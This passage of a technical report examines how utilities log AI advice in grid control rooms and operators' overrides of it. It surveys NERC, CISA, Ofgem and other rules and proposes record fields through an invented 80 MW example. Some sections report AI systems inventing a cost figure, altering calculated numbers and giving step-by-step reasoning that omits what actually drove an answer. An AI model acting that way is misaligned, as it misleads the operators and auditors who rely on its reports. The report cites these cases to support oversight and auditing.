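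The definition of an Operating Instruction almost certainly excludes AI advice. Snohomish PUD, a public utility in Washington State, quotes the definition in its switching manual: a command by operating personnel responsible for real-time operation to change or preserve the state, status, output or input of grid equipment. The definition excludes discussion of "potential options or alternatives". The 80 MW recommendation was not a command and did not come from operating personnel, so it does not qualify.

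If the operator telephones the power station and orders a 50 MW reduction, the call contains an Operating Instruction. The station repeats the figure and the operator confirms it. The resulting evidence can show exactly what the operator ordered without any trace of the AI advice that preceded it. If the operator sends the same reduction through SCADA, there may be no conversation.

TOP-001, the standard on transmission operations, also covers refusing instructions. A power station that receives an Operating Instruction from its transmission operator must comply unless it physically cannot, or unless compliance would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it cannot comply, it must inform the transmission operator. One possible explanation for the gap between 80 and 50 MW is that the operator first ordered 80 and the station could manage only 50. In that case,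 the standard required the station to say so, and the call recording should include the exchange. If the operator decided on 50 alone, no rule required anyone to record the difference, because operators do not have to report declining a machine's recommendation.

The evidence doesn't last long in either case. NERC's operating standards generally require utilities to keep records for the current and previous calendar year, but operator logs and voice recordings for only 90 days. As part of a review of NERC's standards that considered storage costs, NERC's *SER Evidence Retention Recommendations* (2020) proposed cutting the retention of data that take up a lot of space, such as voice recordings, to a rolling three months. The proposal isn't a rule, but adopting it would make slow-moving disputes harder to investigate. Even under the present rules, utilities can lawfully delete the written log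 and the recorded call after 90 days, and these are the only existing records likely to mention the 80 MW.

### The quality of real-time analysis

TOP-001 also requires transmission operators to assess present and potential conditions on their network at least every 30 minutes. TOP-010 requires a procedure for judging the quality of the data and analysis used in these assessments. The procedure must include criteria for evaluating the analysis, a way to indicate its quality to the operator, and actions to take when the quality is poor.

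If the 14:02 tool were part of the utility's real-time assessment, that procedure would cover its output. The utility would need a way to test whether the tool's analysis was good enough to use, and a history of failures could become evidence about the tool. Most advisory tools, however, probably take the results of an assessment and propose a remedy. For those tools, TOP-010 covers the inputs but not the advice.

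Records of input quality can still be useful. Suppose the state estimator had been producing poor results since 13:50 because measurements from one substation had stopped. An operator who saw a warning about this would have had good reason to distrust an 80 MW recommendation based on the same results, even if the operator didn't write that reason down. But the evidence for the 30-minute assessments must be kept for only a rolling 30 days, so it would be the first of these records to be deleted.

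In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on the use of AI in real-time operations. The paper is not binding and did not change any of the retention periods above. FERC's March 2026 order mattered more for records, although it was written for virtualization and other new technologies in general.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

The most specific recommendations on logging come from CISA and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their joint guidance of 3 December 2025 applies to every kind of utility. It is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, should not be read as a mandate or a new legal requirement.

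The agencies recommend that utilities inventory the AI components in their operational technology and log the inputs and outputs of each. Logging the output alone would fill the largest gap in the 14:02 case, because it would record the 80 MW figure. A reviewer would also need the inputs, which are the readings and estimates the tool used, to judge whether 80 MW was sensible.

The agencies also want logs detailed enough to track AI decisions for compliance and forensic analysis, and they want the AI to have an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. Suppose the tool could fill in a draft command on the dispatch screen, and the operator changed 80 to 50 and sent it. If the tool used the operator's account, the log might show one person entering 80 and correcting it to 50, which would look like a typing error. If the tool had its own identity, the log would show a machine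 proposing 80 and a person choosing 50.

The guidance uses the term "audit trail" in an example of a predictive maintenance system, which has read-only access to equipment data and recommends when to take machines out of service. The trail consists of all the AI system's operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. The same approach would work for a tool that advises on dispatch, and the general recommendation to log inputs and outputs already covers both kinds of tool.

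The guidance never recommends logging how the operator responded. A utility could follow every logging recommendation in it and keep an excellent record of the 80 MW advice but no record of why the operator departed from it. The omission is striking because, in the same section, CISA and its partners want operators and engineers to take part in critical decisions and describe humans as ultimately responsible for safety.

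One passage comes close. For AI systems that only advise, the agencies suggest putting recommendations through the utility's existing change management process. Such processes usually require someone to approve or reject a proposed change, often with a reason, so they would also record the response to the recommendation. This would work well for a recommendation to replace a transformer next month but poorly for the 14:02 case, because an operator with an overloaded line can't open a change request and wait for approval.

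The agencies warn that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be hard to produce even where regulators require one, and that language models and deep learning systems often work opaquely. They also consider it an open question whether the tools researchers are developing to explain AI outputs would be adequate for operational technology. These difficulties mostly concern the reasoning inside the model. They are a weak excuse for failing to store what the model displayed, which requires no insight into how the model works.

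CISA and its partners also recommend that contracts for cloud services cover audit capabilities, and that suppliers tell customers if they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice. If the 14:02 tool was known to overstate reductions, such a notice could explain the operator's caution, provided someone passed it on to the control room.

The guidance also recommends pushing data out of the control network instead of giving an AI system inbound access, and passing the data through audited staging buffers on the way to business networks. The agencies propose this for security, but a buffer that retained its contents would also provide a useful record of exactly what the tool received. However, it would create a second store of sensitive grid data, and the agencies warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more precise attacks.

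### Britain, and American gas, nuclear and water rules

Britain has also relied on guidance. In May 2025 Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI, which describes good practice in areas such as governance, risk and staff competence. It applies alongside existing rules and creates no new duties. Ofgem could not enforce the guidance against a network company that failed to log an operator's refusal of an AI recommendation, but it could consider the missing record when investigating a breach of another duty.

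Unlike NERC's rules, American rules for gas pipelines and nuclear plants sometimes require a company to document why its staff departed from a rule. The federal regulation on gas pipeline control rooms requires companies to record shift changes and handovers of responsibility. They must also keep documentation showing that any deviation from their control-room procedures was necessary for safe operation.

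These procedures define controllers' responsibilities in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. Ignoring an AI recommendation is not in itself a deviation from them, but it could become one if the company wrote the AI into its procedures, for instance by requiring controllers to close a valve when a leak-detection tool recommends it. If a controller then left the valve open, the company would need to document why the deviation was necessary. The same regulation also requires a monthly check for another kind of override, safety-related measurements that staff have replaced with manual values for too long.

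The nuclear rules are stricter but apply to rarer events. Long-standing Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations allow a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency when this is immediately necessary to protect the public, if at least a licensed senior operator approves. If the plant departs from its technical specifications, the company must notify the Commission within an hour and later submit a written report. The regulations also classify operating logs as quality records, and the company must keep required records until its licence ends unless another rule sets a different period.

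A nuclear operator who rejects an AI recommendation but stays within the licence does not trigger this emergency reporting. Under the emergency rule, the operator acts with a named person's approval and explains the decision in writing afterwards, so the regulator gets an account without demanding one during the emergency. A utility could follow the same order for important AI overrides.

Federal drinking water rules focus on test results. Water suppliers must keep bacteriological results for five years, chemical results for ten, and records of what they did to correct a violation for three years after the last action. If an AI tool recommended a higher chlorine dose and the operator refused, later test results might show whether the water was safe. The required records would include the refusal only if a violation followed and the operator's decision was part of the correction. State rules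 and permits can also require operating logs, so practice varies among suppliers.

### The rules compared

The table below includes the EU's AI Act for comparison. "Binding" means binding on the companies and systems within an instrument's scope.

| Instrument | Status | Record required or recommended | Retention | Does it cover overrides of AI advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-007 | Binding | Logins, failed access attempts, malicious code | Logs 90 days at control centres; evidence of compliance three calendar years | No |
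| NERC CIP-010 | Binding | Software baselines and authorised changes | Evidence three calendar years | No, but it may identify the tool's version |
| NERC COM-002 | Binding | Protocols for instructions between people, and evidence that staff follow them | Generally the current and previous year; voice recordings 90 days | Only the instruction that results |
| NERC TOP-001 | Binding | Evidence of instructions, inability to comply, and 30-minute assessments | Generally the current and previous year; logs and voice recordings 90 days; assessments 30 days | No, only inability to follow a person's instruction |
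| NERC TOP-010 | Binding | Procedures for judging the quality of data and analysis | Mostly the current and previous year; shorter for some real-time evidence | No |
| NERC white paper, 2024 | Voluntary | No binding record | No binding period | No duty |
| CISA and partners, 2025 | Voluntary | AI inputs, outputs and timestamps, under a distinct AI identity | None given | No, except indirectly through change management |
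| Ofgem guidance, 2025 | Voluntary | Good practice on governance and risk | No binding period | No duty |
| US gas control-room rule | Binding | Shift handovers; reasons for deviating from procedures | No fixed number of years | Only if the procedures incorporate the AI advice |
| US nuclear rules | Binding | Operating logs; reports of emergency departures from technical specifications | Until the licence ends, unless another rule applies | Only if the override involves such a departure |
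| US drinking water rules | Binding | Test results; corrections of violations | Three to ten years for these records | Only if it forms part of correcting a violation |
| EU AI Act | Binding on high-risk systems, for utilities from December 2027 | Automatic logs of relevant events | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Not expressly |

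## What a record of one recommendation must contain

Neither the AI Act nor the North American standards list the fields of a recommendation record, so those below are an engineering proposal that draws on published designs. A sensible starting point is the questions a reviewer will ask. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if checking a rule requires a field that the log never stores, nobody can tell from the log whether the system complied, however many events it contains. In their example, a log shows that an AI agent (a language model that works by calling other software) queried a database, but omits the query and the data that came back, so a reviewer can't reconstruct the event.

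Missing fields are hard to fill in later. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) cites work by Kalinin and colleagues, who reconstructed traces from scanning microscope events but could not fully recover the reasons for the decisions.

The following details of the 14:02 example are invented. A trained predictor forecasts the flow on the line for the next 15 minutes, an optimiser calculates how far to cut the generator, and a language model writes the sentence the operator reads. The line is carrying 416 MW, which is 104% of its 400 MW limit. The utility has configured the tool to bring overloaded lines down to 95% of their limit, in this case 380 MW, so the tool has to remove 36 MW from the line. Cutting the generator by 1 MW lowers the flow on the line by 0.45 MW, so removing 36 MW requires a cut of 80 MW (36 ÷ 0.45).

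### Identifier, times and versions

A unique identifier connects the recommendation to the operator's response, the command and the alarm. Without one, a reviewer has to match records by time, which fails when the tool issues several recommendations for the same line within a minute. If the tool revises a recommendation from 80 MW to 70 MW, the revision needs its own identifier and a pointer to the original.

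The record needs at least three timestamps: when the system took the measurements, when the calculation finished and when the advice appeared on the screen. If the system took the measurements at 14:01:40 and the advice appeared at 14:02:09, the data was already 29 seconds old when the operator could first read the advice. If the operator sent a 50 MW command at 14:02:08, the advice can't have influenced it.

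The record should identify the AI tool as the source of the entry, using an identity that CISA and its partners want kept separate from those of human users. It should also specify which copy of the tool made the recommendation, since a control room may run a test version alongside the working one.

The version field has to cover the program, the model parameter file and the configuration. In the example, the configuration matters most. With a target of 98% instead of 95%, the same program would have recommended a cut of about 53 MW. If an engineer had lowered the target from 98% to 95% the day before, an operator used to the old setting might well have found 80 MW excessive and chosen 50.

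### Inputs and the state of the grid

The record needs the input values so that a reviewer can judge whether the advice was reasonable given the data the tool had. Each value needs a quality flag that marks it as good, old, estimated or typed in by a person. The record also needs the state of the grid, including open breakers, equipment out of service and whether the state estimator had reached a valid solution. The 0.45 MW figure depends on that state and would change if a parallel line went out of service.

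A utility can copy all these values into the record, or it can store references such as "flow on line 12 at 14:01:40" and look up the values in the historian later. References save space and avoid a second copy of sensitive data, but they work only if the historian still returns the value it held when the tool ran, which isn't guaranteed.

Suppose an engineer finds the next day that the line's sensor was reading 4% too high and corrects the historian. The flow at 14:01:40 now appears as 400 MW, exactly at the limit. A reviewer who follows the reference would conclude that the tool recommended a large cut for a line that wasn't overloaded. If the record contains the original 416 MW reading, the reviewer can see that the tool responded sensibly to a faulty measurement.

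Late data can mislead a reviewer. When a communication link fails, substation equipment may store its readings and send them once the link returns. The historian then fills the gap, and the reviewer finds a complete set of measurements that neither the tool nor the operator had at the time of the recommendation. Some historians also drop small changes and interpolate between the remaining points, or replace old readings with averages, so a reference to historian data may return a value that no sensor reported.

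A record can safely refer to data in the historian if the historian stores the original value and every correction, each with its arrival time. A reviewer can then look up the data the historian held at 14:02 and the data it now holds for that time. If the historian can't do this, a reasonable compromise is to copy the few dozen values that directly determine the advice into the record and keep one frozen copy of the full network snapshot for all recommendations based on it to reference.

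### The output, the alternatives and the constraints

The output field should hold the recommended action in a form that software can compare with the command log, including the equipment, the direction and amount of the change, and the resulting set point. These details also prevent confusion between "reduce to 80 MW" and "reduce by 80 MW".

The record should state what each confidence figure measures. The predictor can give a range, for example that the flow will be between 406 and 426 MW in 90% of cases if nobody acts. The optimiser does not calculate a probability. If the language model writes that it is "very confident", the record should store the phrase as displayed text, not as a calculated probability.

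For each alternative, the record should give the predicted result and the reason the tool rejected it. For example, a 50 MW cut would lower the flow to 393.5 MW, or 98.4% of the limit, which would relieve the overload but miss the 95% target. A reviewer could then see that the operator who chose 50 MW dealt with the overload but accepted a smaller safety margin.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a similar practice for AI agents, in which a supervising program logs every proposal it refuses and the rule the proposal would have broken. A grid tool should do the same with its constraints and also list relevant constraints it did not check. In the 14:02 case, an unchecked constraint might be how fast the generator can reduce its output.

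### The display and the expiry time

A record must contain both the value the tool calculated and the value the screen showed, because the operator responds to the screen and the two can differ. For example, the optimiser could calculate 80 MW while the screen shows 60 MW. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) tested a language-model assistant on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. In their design, a separate software layer takes every number in an answer from the calculation results, so the model cannot alter it. When they removed the layer, the calculation results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the answers. The test used a benchmark rather than a working control room.

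Structured logs can replace video for many purposes. *Lightfall* (2026), which describes a control platform for X-ray research facilities, reports that staff can reconstruct a session without screen recordings because the platform logs every AI call with its full parameters and the user behind it. Those logs are enough to establish what the AI did, but the record also needs to show what a person could see, including the displayed text, any warnings, the order of the options and whether some options appeared only after a click.

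The expiry time shows how long the advice was valid. If the advice expired at 14:10 and the operator cut the generator at 14:15, the action doesn't count as accepting the advice. The record should also include how the recommendation ended, since a tool may withdraw or replace its advice before the expiry time.

### Running the model again

A reviewer may want to run the tool on the recorded inputs to confirm that the approved version produces 80 MW. The information needed for this depends on the type of model.

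Recommendations from optimisers are usually the easiest to reproduce. Mylonas and colleagues call a calculation deterministic if identical inputs and configuration produce identical outputs, and note that this does not make the inputs certain. To repeat the calculation, the reviewer needs the network model, the constraints, the version of the solver (the program that searches for the best answer) and its settings. Even then, if two generators relieve an overloaded line equally well, a small change in the solver can change which one it picks. A solver with a time limit may also return a better answer on a faster computer, so the record should state why the solver stopped.

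For a trained predictor, the record must identify the parameter file, the code that prepared the inputs and all the data the forecast used, which may include hours of earlier measurements. The record needs the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, only if the model uses randomness when it makes a forecast. Running the model on different hardware can change the forecast's last decimal places, but this rarely matters unless the forecast is almost exactly at the threshold for issuing a recommendation.

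Large language models are much harder to rerun. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The "temperature" setting controls the randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. Recording a temperature of zero and a seed may not be enough. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that recent research has challenged the belief that these settings guarantee the same output.

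*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes one reason the same question can produce different answers. He and collaborators at the company Thinking Machines Lab identified it in 2025. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds at each step, the totals differ slightly, which can occasionally change a token and all the text after it. The answer can therefore depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which compared results across 12 runtime configurations, adds that users often cannot control the hardware either.

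*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproduction of a model's output is a tractable engineering problem, though the available methods slow the model down. A utility that runs a model on its own machines could accept the slower speed. If a supplier hosts the model, the utility depends on the supplier to offer exact reproduction. The supplier may also update the model under the same product name or withdraw it, and once it withdraws the model, the utility can't run it again, no matter how many settings it recorded.

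The record must therefore contain the model's actual output. The standard replay in *PACE* (2026), a security design for language-model agents, feeds the stored outputs back into the rest of the system and checks that every deterministic step gives the same result as before. A separate "live replay" calls the model again, and the paper treats the result as a non-deterministic replication. In the 14:02 case, a standard replay could confirm that the display software turned the stored output into the recorded screen. A live replay could show whether the model still writes something similar, but a different sentence would not prove the record false.

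### Retrieved documents and intermediate steps

Language models often use material that other software retrieves for them. If the tool used an operating procedure for its 14:02 recommendation, the record must include the passage itself, because the utility may later revise the procedure. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, recommends linking each claim to the evidence that supports or contradicts it, including passages, results from other programs and stored memory.

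*Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) describes an error that the final output hid. Their AI system priced two options for a new substation, each with circuit breakers from a different manufacturer. The totals, about $8.4 million and $8.6 million, looked plausible. A person who checked the logs found that the system appeared to have invented the second price by adding 2.5% to the first option's engineering cost and 5% to its procurement cost. It had failed to find the second manufacturer's breakers because the database listed them under "Mitsubishi" and not "MEPPI".

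Ghosh and Mittal also passed answers about the U.S. electrical code through a chain of AI agents, each of which rewrote the text. Across 30 queries, the answers began to lose essential content after the second or third rewrite and were generally off topic after the fifth. If a utility's tool uses such a chain, the record should include the text each agent passes on, so that a reviewer can find where an error began.

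### What a logged explanation proves

Suppose the screen displayed, "Line 12 is above its limit. Reducing generator 3 is the most effective remedy." The stored text proves what the tool showed the operator, which matters for judging the operator's response. It does not prove what produced the 80 MW figure. In this example the text can't have produced it, because the optimiser had calculated the figure before the language model wrote anything. The 95% target and the 0.45 MW effect, which are missing from the text, explain the figure better.

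The problem remains if a language model both chooses the action and explains it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the process that led to the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's step-by-step reasoning can persuade readers without being faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers added a hint at a particular answer to a prompt. The hint significantly shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned it. Similarly, a model in a control room might recommend generator 3 because a handover note says "generator 3 usually fixes this", but cite only the line's loading.

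Other researchers test faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts its reasoning, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A supplier's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness on another.

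Explanations still have some value as evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar situations, and finds that models' self-explanations do help. A reviewer could apply this test to the 14:02 recommendation. If the 95% target explains it, lowering the flow in the inputs from 416 to 408 MW should reduce the recommended cut to about 62 MW. If the tool still recommends 80 MW, the explanation is incomplete or wrong. A correct prediction would be good evidence of how the tool generally behaves, but weaker evidence of what happened inside it at 14:02.

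The record should keep the displayed explanation separate from calculated reasons, such as the constraint that determined the recommendation. It should label a language model's reasoning as stated reasoning, not as the cause of the recommendation.

### Decision records compared with simpler logs

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested whether a fuller record answers more of an auditor's questions. Brain API is a prototype that compares several ways of carrying out a request, removes those that break a policy and selects one of the rest. It saves the result as a "decision artifact", which is designed to contain the request, the policy versions, the context, the options, the selected plan, the rejected alternatives and the reasons.

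Chernov compared these artifacts with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed change at a time. The test used published rules for Kubernetes, which manages software across groups of servers. The last column below restates the six questions for the 14:02 case.

| Auditor's question | Decision artifact | Admission log | Equivalent at 14:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
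| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes | Did the 80 MW plan pass the tool's checks? |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No | Which plan did the tool recommend? |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No | Did the tool consider 50 MW? |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes | Why did it reject 50 MW? |
| Was another compliant option available? | Yes | No | Did any other plan pass every check? |
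| Can an auditor re-derive the decision? | Yes | No | Does the recorded ranking lead to 80 MW? |

The artifacts contained answers to an average of 6.0 questions, and the admission logs to 2.0. Chernov wrote the paper alone, designed the system and chose the questions, and so has a stake in this result. The result also follows partly from the setup, because an admission controller receives only one proposal and so has no alternatives to log. Chernov acknowledges this and describes the evaluation as small.

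Chernov could re-derive all ten decisions from the artifacts alone, but this shows only that each selected option was the highest-ranked one in the record that had passed the policy checks. The re-derivation would succeed in the 14:02 case even if the 416 MW reading were wrong.

The prototype also scored six out of six without storing context, such as conditions at the time of the decision. It kept only an identifier for the request, and none of the six questions depended on the missing information. For a grid tool, this gap would be serious, because the right action depends on the flows and equipment at that moment. The comparison supports recording alternatives and reasons for rejection, but it doesn't show that a record with a perfect score is complete.

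### Checking the fields against published lists

Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, offer a separate check. The authors, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, catalogue ways in which AI systems can fall short of the AI Act. Five of them concern logging:

| Logging gap | Do the fields above close it? |
|---|---|
| The log misses some types of event | Partly. The tool also needs entries for failures and for runs that produce no recommendation |
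| Entries lack required fields or don't link inputs to outputs | Mostly. The operator's identity and risk flags are missing |
| The utility or provider keeps logs for less than six months | No. Retention is a separate setting |
| People write the log by hand, or the system logs only a sample | Only if the tool records every recommendation automatically |
| The log doesn't identify the system version | Yes |

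Driouich and colleagues describe the fields in the second row as mandatory, but for utility systems that is their interpretation of Article 12. Their evidence is also thin, since they examined nine AI systems and found only two of the five logging gaps. A vision system had too short a retention period, and a generative system had missing fields.

The recommendation record should show which workstation displayed the advice and which account was logged in there. A risk flag is also worth adding to show the urgency level the tool assigned to the problem. The operator's decision belongs in the response record.

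Other lists cover the steps between input and output. Ghosh and Mittal recommend "self-documenting" systems, which they say are still in early pilots. These systems would log at least the algorithm's setup, the versions of the language models and connected tools, the configuration and random seed, intermediate files, final results and the progress of any optimisation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) recommends explaining rejected assumptions. For example, the 14:02 tool might have left out planned switching work because nobody had confirmed the schedule.

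A common format may also be coming. ISO/IEC's logging standard includes an information model, a shared structure for describing logged events. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists a 2026 edition and a final draft of the European version. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the European version's publication date. Until then, a utility can specify the fields in its contract with the supplier.

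### The complete record for 14:02

With these additions, the recommendation record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | R-1402-01; replaces no earlier recommendation | Which advice did the operator respond to? |
| Times | Measurements 14:01:40; calculation finished 14:02:07; displayed 14:02:09 | Could the advice have influenced the command? |
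| AI identity | Line-overload adviser, working copy, own account | Did the AI or a person create the entry? |
| Versions | Program 3.2; predictor file 18; solver 9.1; language model revision 6; configuration 57, target 95% | Which model and settings produced the advice? |
| Inputs | Line 12: 416 MW, good; limit: 400 MW; generator 3: 310 MW, good; line 14: 212 MW, estimated because the reading was old | Was the advice reasonable given the data? |
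| Grid state | State estimator solution valid; line 15 out of service; 0.45 MW effect per MW; full snapshot in frozen copy 8841 | What was the condition of the network? |
| Intermediate steps | Forecast without action: 416 MW, 90% range 406–426; solver stopped at best solution; language model's full prompt and raw output attached, temperature 0, seed 11; no documents retrieved | Where could an error have entered? |
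| Rejected assumptions | Switching planned for 14:20 will reduce the flow; schedule unconfirmed | What did the tool leave out? |
| Output | Reduce generator 3 by 80 MW, from 310 to 230 MW | What did the AI recommend? |
| Confidence | Expected flow 380 MW; 90% range 370–390 | How certain was the predicted result? |
| Alternatives | Reduce by 50 MW: expected flow 393.5 MW, 90% range 383.5–403.5; rejected because it misses the 95% target | Was there another reasonable option? |
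| Constraints | Line limit, generator minimum and loss of any one line or generator: passed. Speed of generator reduction: not checked, no data | Was the plan safe and feasible? |
| Risk flag | High: line above limit | How urgent did the problem appear? |
| Display | "Line 12 is above its limit. Reducing generator 3 is the most effective remedy. Reduce by 80 MW." Alternatives behind a "More options" button | What could the operator see? |
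| Displayed to | Dispatch desk 2, with the account logged in there | Who could have seen it? |
| Expiry | 14:10:00; any earlier withdrawal logged under the same identifier | Was the advice still valid when the operator acted? |

With this record and the command log, a reviewer would know that the operator's 50 MW cut was likely to clear the overload, but with less margin than the utility had configured. At the top of the forecast range, the line would still have been slightly above its limit, at 403.5 MW. The reviewer would also know from the record to ask power station staff how quickly generator 3 could reduce its output, and to ask whoever planned the 14:20 switching whether the operator had reason to expect it to go ahead.

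## Recording what the operator did and why

The recommendation record shows how the tool arrived at 80 MW, and the response record must show how the operator chose 50 MW. None of the rules above prescribes the response record's contents, so the classes and fields below are again an engineering proposal.

### The possible responses

| Response | What the operator does | How software detects it |
|---|---|---|
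| Acceptance | Carries out the advice as given | An "accept" button, or a linked command with the recommended value |
| Acceptance after a change | Edits the advice, then acts on it | The value sent differs from the value recommended |
| Rejection | Decides against the advice | A "reject" button |
| Deferral | Postpones the decision | A "later" button that sets a new deadline |
| Lapse | Leaves no response | The expiry time passes |
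| Later reversal | Undoes an action taken on the advice | An opposite command, which the operator confirms as a reversal |
| Switching the AI off | Stops all advice, or one function | A change in the tool's settings, with the account and time |

Changes, rejections, reversals and switch-offs are all overrides, but lapses are not. Software cannot always identify reversals correctly. For example, if the operator raises generator 3 back to 310 MW an hour later because demand has grown, the command looks like a reversal but has nothing to do with the advice.

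The utility also has to decide how large a difference counts as a change to the recommendation. An operator who cuts 79 MW instead of the recommended amount because the generator moves in coarse steps has, for most purposes, accepted the recommendation. If the record keeps both the recommended and actual cuts, a reviewer can apply a different tolerance later.

One recommendation can receive several responses. The operator might defer the advice at 14:03, cut the generator by 50 MW at 14:06 and reverse the cut at 14:15. Each response needs its own entry, since a single status field would hold only the last one. If the operator switches off the AI, the log needs the start and end times, or a reviewer could assume the AI had nothing to recommend during that period.

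Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a general framework for human oversight and apply it to air traffic control, among other fields. In that example, controllers can accept, override or modify a recommendation, or temporarily disable an AI function. They can also seek verification from pilots, supervisors or ground staff, and escalate a problem to technical support or log it for later evaluation. Verification and escalation are steps towards a decision, so a utility could log them as events under the same recommendation. For example, if the operator rang the power station before choosing 50 MW, the utility could log the call as an event.

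Some control-room designs make the classes hard to tell apart. In March 2020, PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, presented a proposal for software to automatically approve a dispatch solution if no dispatcher had approved it by a deadline (PJM, 2020). Under such a rule, a log with only an "approved" field would make automatic approvals look like a person's decisions. At the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, one optimiser creates instructions in bulk, and the control room gives them what NESO describes as a high-level check before they go out. A record of that check should identify the whole batch, so that a reviewer doesn't assume someone checked each instruction individually.

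### An approval log in use

Every five minutes, software at PJM calculates how much each power station should produce, and a person reviews the result. The software is a conventional optimiser, not AI. Shah (2024), in *Education*, puts this review at about two minutes. According to training slides from PJM (2020), the dispatcher approves a solution by selecting one of three buttons, each for a version with a different manual adjustment. One click can therefore record the version chosen, the time and the versions rejected.

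*Synchronized Reserve Events* (2021), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, used approval times to reconstruct two emergencies. On 9 March 2021 a generating unit failed, and PJM called on its reserves. The first solution to account for the loss was ready at 7:51:58, about two and a half minutes after the call. It came in three versions. The low version added nothing to forecast demand, while the others added 500 and 1,000 MW and showed a shortage of reserves. Nobody approved those two, and the times suggest that the dispatcher approved the low version at 7:54:07.

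The published timeline includes no reason for that choice. Supply and demand were back in balance about four minutes after the call, shortly before the approval, so the dispatcher may have seen no need to plan for extra demand. But the low version produced a reserve price of $34.40, while the others produced $850 and $681. The owner of a power station that would have earned a higher price might want to know the dispatcher's actual reason for choosing the low version.

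### When the action and the advice coincide

An operator may act before seeing the advice, which is clear when the command time is earlier than the display time. A command sent a second after the advice appeared was probably independent too, since hardly anyone can read a recommendation, judge it and enter a command that quickly. The display time shows only that the advice was on the screen, so the utility could label very fast commands "influence unclear" and ask the operator afterwards.

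Operators can also do what the tool recommends for a reason of their own. Suppose the power station had called to report a vibrating turbine, and the operator had cut generator 3 by 80 MW to protect it. The command would match the tool's advice, so software would count it as an acceptance. Only the operator's stated reason or the recorded call could correct that. The response record therefore needs an option such as "same action, different reason", or the utility will overestimate how often its staff follow the tool.

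The opposite error can occur when the operator orders the cut by telephone, because the tool receives no command and may record that the recommendation lapsed. During the emergencies that Monitoring Analytics examined, PJM used an "all-call" to ask every resource to raise its output. The last solution approved before such an event may stay in effect, although it doesn't adequately reflect the operator's verbal instructions. A log of approvals alone would then misstate what PJM had asked power stations to do. A "done by phone" button could close the recommendation and link to the call recording, and historian data could confirm that the generator changed its output.

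When a supervisor orders an override, the record should name both the supervisor who decided and the operator who carried out the decision, and the reason should come from the supervisor. For example, if the supervisor said "take 50, not 80", the operator entered the command but the supervisor overrode the advice. Gaube and colleagues note that authority in air traffic control may be divided in this way, with controllers deciding for their own sectors and supervisors deciding whether to switch systems on or off.

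### Matching a response to a command

The most reliable way to match a command to a recommendation is to draft the command from the recommendation. The operator opens the draft, changes 80 to 50 and sends it. SCADA gives the command its own number, and the software stores that number beside the recommendation's identifier, R-1402-01. The equipment doesn't need to receive the identifier, because the link can be stored in a separate table.

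The link may have to be kept through several handovers between systems. Benner (2018) traces an approved PJM solution from the dispatcher's review through a database into the energy management system, where automatic generation control passes it to SCADA. One approval can therefore lead to many instructions, so the table must allow many instructions to be linked to the same approval.

A direct connection from the tool to SCADA also creates a path for an attacker. Keeping the tool read-only is safer and fits the advice of CISA and its partners to push data out of the control network. When sending a command, the operator picks the recommendation from a short list on the SCADA screen, and SCADA exports the command and recommendation together to the audit trail.

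Without a shared identifier, software has to guess from time and equipment. A simple rule might treat the first command to generator 3 between 14:02:09 and 14:10:00 as the response. The rule fails in several ordinary situations:

| What happened | What the rule reports |
|---|---|
| The operator ignored the advice, and at 14:06 someone sent a reduction scheduled the day before | Acceptance, perhaps after a change |
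| The operator relieved the line by cutting generator 5 | Lapse |
| The operator cut generator 3 by 30 MW at 14:04 and by 20 MW at 14:07 | A 30 MW response and an unexplained command |
| The operator acted on a second recommendation for generator 3, issued at 14:05 | A response to the first recommendation |
| The operator ordered the cut by telephone | Lapse |

A longer time window or a longer list of equipment would catch more responses to the recommendation but also more unrelated commands. In Shah's PJM example, a solar plant is producing 50 MW, but outdated data puts its available output at 100 MW. The software orders it up to 100 MW to relieve an overloaded line and then treats the overload as solved. The extra 50 MW never arrives, so the dispatcher has to order a different power station to act. A rule that checked only the solar plant would record an accepted recommendation and miss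 the correction.

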